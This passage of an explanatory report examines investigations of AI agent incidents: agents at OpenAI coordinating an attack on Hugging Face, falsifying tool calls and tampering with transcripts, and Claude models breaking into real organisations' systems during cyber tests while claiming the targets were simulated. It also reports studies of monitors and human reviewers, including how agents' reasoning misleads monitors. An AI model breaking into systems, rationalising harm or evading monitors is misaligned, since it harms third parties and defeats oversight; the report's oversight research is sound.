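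4. They recorded whether the search had found the exact action, only the agent responsible, or neither.

The search found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for six more. It could not trace the one remaining message. The table in METR's appendix lists seven messages for which only the agent was found, so its rows add up to 101 instead of 100. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

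For 99% of the sampled messages, the transcripts included the agent responsible. They included the action itself for only 93%, so an agent's transcript can be missing part of its work.

A sample of 100 messages gives only an estimate of the share that can be traced. If a share *p* of *n* sampled messages can be traced, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 93 out of 100, this is √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 2.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a 95% range of about 88% to 98%. This formula is slightly inaccurate for shares so close to 100%, and an exact calculation gives 86% to 97%. For 99 out of 100, the exact range is about 94.6% to just under 100%.

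METR concludes that its dataset covered agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity and contained a bit over 90% of that activity. The first claim is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. The second matches the best estimate, although the true figure could be as low as 86%. These percentages are for all ordinary messages, whereas the earlier 30% was for messages about the attack, but the increase is too large for that difference to matter much.

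If coverage is 93%, about 4,400 of the 63,000 messages have no matching action in the transcripts. The exact range allows for about 1,800 to 8,800.

The check also counts messages rather than agents, so agents that wrote a lot affect the result far more than quiet ones. If 100 agents with missing transcripts had posted five messages each, they would account for 500 of the 63,000 messages, or 0.8%. The search could miss all 100 agents and still be expected to trace about 99% of messages. The dataset's selection rule should have picked up agents that read the board without posting, but the check cannot confirm that it did.

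Messages are also an imperfect guide to the attack itself, because an agent could spend hours inside Hugging Face's systems and post only one short report. A more direct test would be to take a random sample of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Restarts and missing times

Many of the gaps arose because an agent's isolated environment sometimes restarted and returned the agent to an earlier state. This erased the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but its posts stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its record of writing them. The agent remarked in its chain of thought on seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

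Other transcripts seem to have ended too soon. Three sampled messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the writer's transcript had stopped. A background program posted the third message, so the agent may have finished while the program was still running.

The investigators separately estimated that restarts had erased about 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board. This fits the message check, in which restarts were only one of several causes of missing actions.

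The 93% figure is an average, and coverage may have been worse around the time the attack began to spread, because two of the larger waves of restarts occurred then, late on 10 July and early on 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they never learned what it was or whether these agents would otherwise have managed to cheat on their tasks.

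The investigators also had to estimate the missing times of individual actions. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that displayed the date or received a response from a web server. The investigators used these known times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly.

Suppose a transcript shows 10:00 at step 20 and 10:30 at step 80. Step 40 is a third of the way between them, so the method places it at 10:10. But if step 21 was a 25-minute wait, the remaining steps took place in the last five minutes, and step 40 happened at about 10:27.

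To test the method, the investigators hid known times and predicted them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because most known times are close to other known times. The worst error was about nine hours, and errors were largest near the start or end of a transcript and where known times were scarce.

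OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times for the ten actions they had used as fixed points were correct to within a few seconds, and their estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but much less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first.

### Activity outside the dataset

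The message check could sample only the main board, and agents had other ways to communicate. Some had set up another board in Artifactory about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. METR found nothing that contradicted this figure but did not check it closely.

Agents also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. The investigators searched their transcripts for such exchanges and concluded that they were a small minority of the total. But most of those transcripts had been included because the agents had used the main board. A group that communicated only elsewhere could be missing from both the board and the transcripts, and tracing more messages from the board would not reveal it.

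The copy of the board may also have been incomplete. It dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. Any messages they deleted before OpenAI made the copy could not have been in the sample. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think it unlikely that deletions affected their findings much.

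The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI had chosen. On 6 July OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy after a security problem, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, which showed that agents were already exchanging messages on 26 June. For the next ten days, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the investigators had missed no critical steps.

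## Why did Anthropic have to correct its first account of its own incidents?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it mostly blamed mistakes in the test setup. In September it added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and withdrew much of its explanation for the other three. A better search would have found the fourth incident but would not have prevented the faulty explanation, because Anthropic had the transcripts of the other three from the start and had concluded more from them than they supported.

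All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". Irregular built all four, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

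### The missing transcripts

Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that the first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later explained that this number included only the runs it believed could have reached the internet, though its exactness can make it look like a full count. Anthropic had relied on an AI-run search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of runs that also had access.

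Even a perfect reading of all 141,006 transcripts could not have revealed that others were missing or what they contained. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it had to assemble transcripts for METR, and it did not say how many there were.

The set contained a run from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had given its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the exit command failed because of a separate mistake in Anthropic's setup, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet and entered an outside organisation's machine, where it used a stored password to become an administrator and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

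This run also weakened Anthropic's July explanation that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning blocks, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise.

### What the wider scan could miss

Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs such as public network addresses and selected just under 2% of the transcripts, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The scan found no further incidents of similar severity, but either stage could have missed some.

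The first stage can detect an agent's internet use only if it leaves a sign in the transcript. If an agent runs a script that sends files out through a server on the company's own network, the transcript might contain only the script's name and the server's private address. The software could also remove a public address when it shortens a long output. If an agent did serious damage inside the company's own network without using the internet, the first stage would have no basis for passing the transcript on.

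In the second stage, Claude might misjudge the evidence even if it has all of it. The transcript includes the agent's own reasoning, which can persuade a reader that a harmful act was harmless. This happened when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on these incidents. Claude also had to judge severity, so there may be less serious cases that Anthropic did not report.

Auditors could not rule out missed break-ins by reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage discarded. If they read 3,000 and found no break-ins, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.1%, or about 472,000 transcripts. Lowering that limit to 100 transcripts would require reading about 14 million. Testing the scan with planted break-ins would be more practical. If it caught all 60 planted break-ins, auditors could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of similar ones.

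The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could afford a search on this scale. Anthropic began the wide scan only after it had found all four incidents, so the headline has the order of events wrong. Anthropic had lacked a complete list of the runs that could reach the internet, and it wrote in July that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or reading the network logs more thoroughly, would have helped.

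### The July explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models in their prompts that there was no internet access and asked them to attack something, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. The next day Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reported the company's view that a misunderstanding with its testing partner was the cause.

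The July report also contained evidence against this explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to believing the internet was simulated. Anthropic described that belief as false, but added that how far Mythos 5 went was not ideal.

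Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew the claim. The company now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that the models were reckless, meaning they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

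An agent that attacks a company because it thinks the company is simulated will probably write that the company is simulated. An agent that is determined to finish its task and needs an excuse may write the same thing. Anthropic could not tell these cases apart by rereading what the agent wrote, so it had to run experiments.

### Rerunning the agent with different evidence

The most useful experiments relied on resampling. Researchers cut a transcript off just before a harmful action, change something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. This works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, based on the text it is given. If the model attacked because it thought the target was simulated, adding evidence that the target is real should make attacks less common.

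Mythos 5's exercise included a document saying that an employee of the fictional company would periodically install a particular Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under it. It looked for phone numbers and cryptocurrency to open an email account, and eventually found a free provider. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

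Anthropic resampled five turns at a time from action 58, when the model was exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan. The researchers added details, such as security certificates, that made the internet look either more real or more fake. With the real-looking details at action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, whichever details the researchers added.

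These results are hard to reconcile with the July explanation, but they don't show that the model's beliefs were irrelevant. When the researchers inserted an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Only near certainty seems to have stopped it. That supports the charge of recklessness even if all its statements about a simulation were sincere, because a careful agent would also stop when there was a serious possibility of harm.

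Anthropic also tested whether the model was simply continuing what it had already started. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

The other two models behaved differently:

| Model and behaviour measured | Unchanged transcript | Researchers' change | After the change |
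|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model: stops its attack within ten actions | 5.5% | Company's name replaced with a fictitious one | 0% |
| | | Reasoning begins with a statement that the target is real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7: engages with the real company's site | 69% | Registration record of a years-old business added | 67% |
| | | Site displays a notice forbidding access | 23% |
| | | Operator's note forbids access | 0% |

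After its target shut down, the internal research model attacked another organisation's system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that the model that stopped was its most recent one. But when the researchers reran the model from that point in the transcript, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript showed just one of many possible outcomes, and it was an unusually good one.

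The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If the chances were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

This model also seemed more willing to quit than Mythos 5. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

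Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, whose site the model could reach. The model thought the company was real and never relied on the idea of a simulation, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and mistakenly believed that it had permission. It downloaded users' records and, as Anthropic added in September, deleted a user's account. In reruns, the model questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. The registration record made no difference because the model already thought the company was real, but notices about permission changed its behaviour a great deal.

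Anthropic did not resample the January incident, which it had discovered too recently to study in the same depth.

### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the incoming evidence as real in about 1% of cases. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored whether it was real in 27%.

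The comparison is a little unfair to the original model. The researchers asked the copies directly whether the output was real, but nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the incident. The copies also weren't given the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which had given Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to doubt any single sign that the output was real.

That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 100 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds by about a million, making the real internet roughly 10,000 times as likely as a simulation. In practice, outputs are not independent, since anyone who built one convincing fake website could have built ten. Even so, Mythos 5 never systematically tested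 whether it was on the real internet.

The internal research model ran tests and spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether it was in a simulation. Some of the evidence did suggest that it was, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, while the model had originally judged 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the error was not a fluke.

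### Asking the model

In another test, the researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real.

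The figure later jumped to about 40%, right after the software condensed the earlier part of the transcript to save space. Condensing it added no evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the answers depended partly on how the model's earlier work was presented to it.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1 or 2% after they asked this question.

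Small changes in wording altered answers like these. They show that the model's account was unstable, but they are poor evidence of what it believed at the time. In every answer, for example, the internal research model at least partly conceded that it had been biased. But in the exchange that Anthropic published, the researchers had first told it that it was explaining away the evidence, and a model inclined to agree with people might concede the point for that reason alone.

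### Measuring the model's internal activity

Finally, Anthropic looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulated environment in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a sign that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

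Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive because the autoencoder can produce false details and the template lens produces only single words. Some descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". This could indicate bad faith or simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading.

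### How strong is the revised explanation?

Anthropic says it puts the most trust in the models' reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet its July mistake came from relying on the models' reasoning. Resampling is less familiar, but it is the best evidence for the revision because it measures a model's behavior and doesn't rely on the model to report honestly on itself.

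Resampling has its own weaknesses. An edited transcript never reproduces the original environment exactly. The reruns also start after the model has already taken questionable steps, so they may exaggerate how ready it was to misbehave. AI models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions, such as the fall from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7, than in any single percentage.

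A full simulation of the incidents avoids the problem of starting partway through, but it can't show what a model would have done if it had wrongly treated a real environment as fake. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

Separate evidence comes from AISI's own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI found that Mythos 5 often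 treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions.

AISI also found that the model continued after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. That is worse than Anthropic's September result, in which a single clear statement stopped the original attack. When Anthropic replayed the GitHub case from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 carried out the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%, so the situation alone can't explain the behaviour.

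### Was it right to publish so soon?

Anthropic attributes both errors partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It found the first three within a day of starting its review and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days in. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had waited for its September analysis, they might have gone another six weeks without knowing that someone had their credentials.

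But those organisations needed to know what the models had accessed, and Anthropic could have told them that without explaining why the models had done it. Without delaying the report, it could also have published on 30 July that the models *wrote* that they were in a simulation, and that it had not yet tested whether this explained their actions. Anthropic did say that the report reflected its current understanding and that it would update any details that changed. But it also used the untested explanation to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's, which made the explanation sound more certain than it was.

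Waiting does not guarantee accuracy either. The September report originally said that the malicious package had stayed on PyPI for about 90 minutes and that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems. A day later Anthropic corrected the figures to less than an hour and one system. The rushed July report had been closer on both points, giving roughly an hour and one company.

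Outsiders could check the first of these details. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, used public PyPI records to show that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication. Download statistics showed 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard installation program. This is consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once.

An outside check of the explanation itself will take longer. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents, gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, and runs for an initial eight weeks. METR appears to have published no findings by early November. It has released other work on Anthropic since the agreement, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August report. The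 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the incident investigation.

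## How reliable are the models and people who read the logs?

A complete log helps an overseer only if someone reads it correctly. AI models and people both misread logs, and people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

A model or person reading the logs can miss a harmful run or flag a harmless one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain an unauthorized deletion, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine runs with a deletion and about 100 harmless runs, so about one flag in 12 will be correct. After dismissing many false alarms, a person checking the flags may dismiss a real deletion too.

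### Analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation

Most of the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed subagents.

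METR reports that these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days, which gave the investigators a second large body of text to review. The pages were hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts but had no time to read much of the output from three of them.

The investigators caught some errors late. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of an early draft of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up.

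The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described the change as something harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second review does little to correct this kind of error if the reviewer has the same bias. In this case, a second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

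Each search tended to find only what its instructions described. A search for communication outside the main message board missed a channel in which agents edited the descriptive fields of stored files. A search for deleted messages found that channel by accident. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with falsified calls but missed those of the agent that had founded the message board. METR thinks it missed them mainly because the falsification was complicated and ran in background processes.

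The wording of a search could also change a main result. The final search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The figure was around 50% in earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

GPT-5.6 Sol itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators never caught an analysis agent lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

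The investigators still defended their use of AI, because without it the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. These conclusions come from a single investigation, which had no answer key for checking the analysis agents' work. It is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes AI readers make, but not of how often they make them, because the investigators could count only the mistakes they caught.

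### Anthropic's monitors and Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had something closer to an answer key when it ran its monitors on three of its own incidents, because it already knew that the models had broken into real systems. It tested three existing kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
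| Auto mode: share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: result with the chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Incident flagged |

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop people from using Claude to attack others. They would have stopped all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off during cybersecurity tests because they can detect hacking but cannot distinguish an authorised exercise from a real break-in.

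Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, uses a classifier to check each proposed action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone.

After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. If blocks were independent, auto mode would block all of three given actions 29% of the time at Mythos 5's rate, but only 0.03% at the internal model's rate. Blocks probably come in clusters, so the real gap may be smaller. Anthropic suspects that auto mode let the internal model's actions through because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which it is instructed to allow.

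The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. Claude Opus 4.8 does the first reading, and a filter then removes some of its flags. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions. It would have flagged two of the three incidents, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most.

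Anthropic says its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch all of this behaviour. But it described them publicly a month after disclosing the incidents, so this result has the same limits as OpenAI's tests on its own past failures.

### What a monitor gains and loses by reading the reasoning

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation, where its actions would have harmed nobody. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought but kept the instructions, tool calls and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

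In the internal model's case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was doing. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or tool outputs, possibly because they did not make clear that the model had harmed anyone. A monitor that read every transcript without the reasoning would therefore have caught Mythos 5 but missed the internal model.

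An agent's reasoning helps a monitor when the agent admits something that its actions don't reveal, but the admission may come after the damage. The reasoning misleads a monitor when the agent's account is wrong and the monitor adopts it, as METR's analysis agents did. A sincere mistake can persuade a monitor, as a lie can. Anthropic found only weak signs that Mythos 5 was less certain than it claimed.

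An operator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate a run if either version flags it. This would have caught all three incidents but would produce more false alarms. If each version flags 1% of harmless runs, the two together will flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

Anthropic did not report how often the version without reasoning flags harmless exercises, so the 50% might partly reflect a tendency to flag hacking in general. The internal model's case makes this less likely, because the same monitor flagged none of that model's tool calls, which also involved hacking. Three incidents from one company are too few to be sure either way.

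### Long transcripts

A monitor that works well on short transcripts may fail on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which monitors had to tell apart two kinds of artificial agent session, ranging from 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, both kinds were equally likely to produce any given transcript, and the monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, about the same as guessing.

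No monitor could have done better. If the two kinds of session are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *TV*)/2, where *TV* is the total variation distance between their transcripts. It is 0 when both kinds produce every transcript equally often and 1 when they never produce the same transcript. Extra pages don't help if nothing on them depends on the answer, just as more speedometer readings could not reveal the cart's position.

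Longer sessions did reduce accuracy when the transcripts contained useful evidence. In the condition where monitors did best, accuracy was 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions. The decline was very uneven across monitors. Two of the seven were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, so their short-session scores did not predict the failure. An average can hide such a failure; for example, five monitors at 98% and two at 52% would average 85%.

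Sixty-four turns is also short compared with real work. The coding sessions that SyFI TraceLab measured averaged about 92 tool calls, and the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were far longer. Operators would have to test a monitor on transcripts as long as those their own agents produce.

Such tests need transcripts with known correct labels, which are scarce. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, names the lack of fully verifiable labels as a central difficulty. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect monitor will score only 95%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* also measures only whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, not whether it can find the step where the misbehaviour occurred. After a correct flag on a million-token transcript, someone may still have to read much of it to find that step.

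### Testing a diagnosis by changing one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested readers' diagnoses without labels. They gave AI models the transcript of a failed run and asked each one to name the decisive step and a better action. They then restored the environment to just before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue on its own. A diagnosis counts as useful if the agent then succeeds.

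An agent may also succeed on a second try by luck, so the experiment includes a placebo. From the same step, the agent repeats its original action and carries on in the same way. Each version runs five times:

causal repair = (successes with the new action)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5

When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, the researchers could have credited those successes to a worthless diagnosis.

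The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing something. Nine of the 13 models tested as diagnosers replaced the email at step 43. With seven of those replacements, the agent succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo, a causal repair of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three with its original action, so the change lowered its success rate by 60 points.

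Across 62 failures, the average repair ranged from 32 points for the lowest-scoring model to 51 for the highest, Grok 4.7. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

A repair can work without identifying the original cause. An agent might skip the refund policy at step 5 and issue the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could fix the run, and so could correcting the refund, but only the skipped policy explains the mistake. The test is therefore incomplete for an overseer who wants to know why an agent acted as it did.

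Agreement between models was a weak guide to which diagnoses worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular with the other models in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repair. The rank correlation between agreement and repair scores was 0.43, which is imprecise because the repair scores were so close.

Individual diagnoses also varied between runs. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna a second time on the same failures, its average repair hardly changed (33.5 points compared with 37.1). But it chose the same step in only 74% of cases, and its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. An overseer explaining one incident would be unwise to rely on a single reading, even from a model that does well on average.

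### Live supervision

Reading a transcript after a failure is easier in one respect than supervising an agent, because the reader knows that something went wrong. In a second experiment, Canale and Soulis showed recorded runs to models one step at a time, pausing before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. The supervising model could replace one action per run. It did not know whether the run would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs succeeded.

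Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Repair after the event | Repair when supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live than after the event (the table's figures are rounded), and this was the only statistically significant difference. It tended to intervene too early. In 40% of runs, it intervened before the step it named when diagnosing the same failure afterwards. In addition, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors, and the agent could still make its mistake after reading.

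The two best live supervisors were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also had the highest score in the table for repair after the event. GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly as high on repair but came last of the five live supervisors. Only one of the four models in the table showed a clear gap between repair and live supervision, so the result is a reason to test live supervision separately but does not yet establish a general rule.

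These were controlled experiments, but they used a single simulated business and small models as the agents. One of those agent models produced 41 of the 62 failures. The transcripts averaged about 14,000 tokens, and the agents were making honest mistakes. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models that read these transcripts would read one of several million tokens, or one that an agent had tampered with.

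### People who check an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on human reviewers. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed them in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

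Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

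| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where people checked the code but too generally to expose the defect, such as by asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants had the revealing evidence in front of them but did not see what it meant.

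Participants were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unfixed. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for silent defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Participants then saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Average confidence on these tasks changed little, from 4.17 to 4.09.

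Some other measures were more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. On the defects they fixed, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues found ratings of thoroughness useful when they compared one person's ratings with each other, but not when they compared different people. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements were not a reliable sign either.

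A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on the defects chosen, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The participants were checking short pieces of code rather than agent transcripts, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. A professional responsible for a live system might do better, or might do worse with thousands of lines to read and a deadline. The experiment shows that people can check an agent's work, miss a serious fault and feel sure they have not, but it doesn't give a general detection rate for human overseers.

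### Attention and skill

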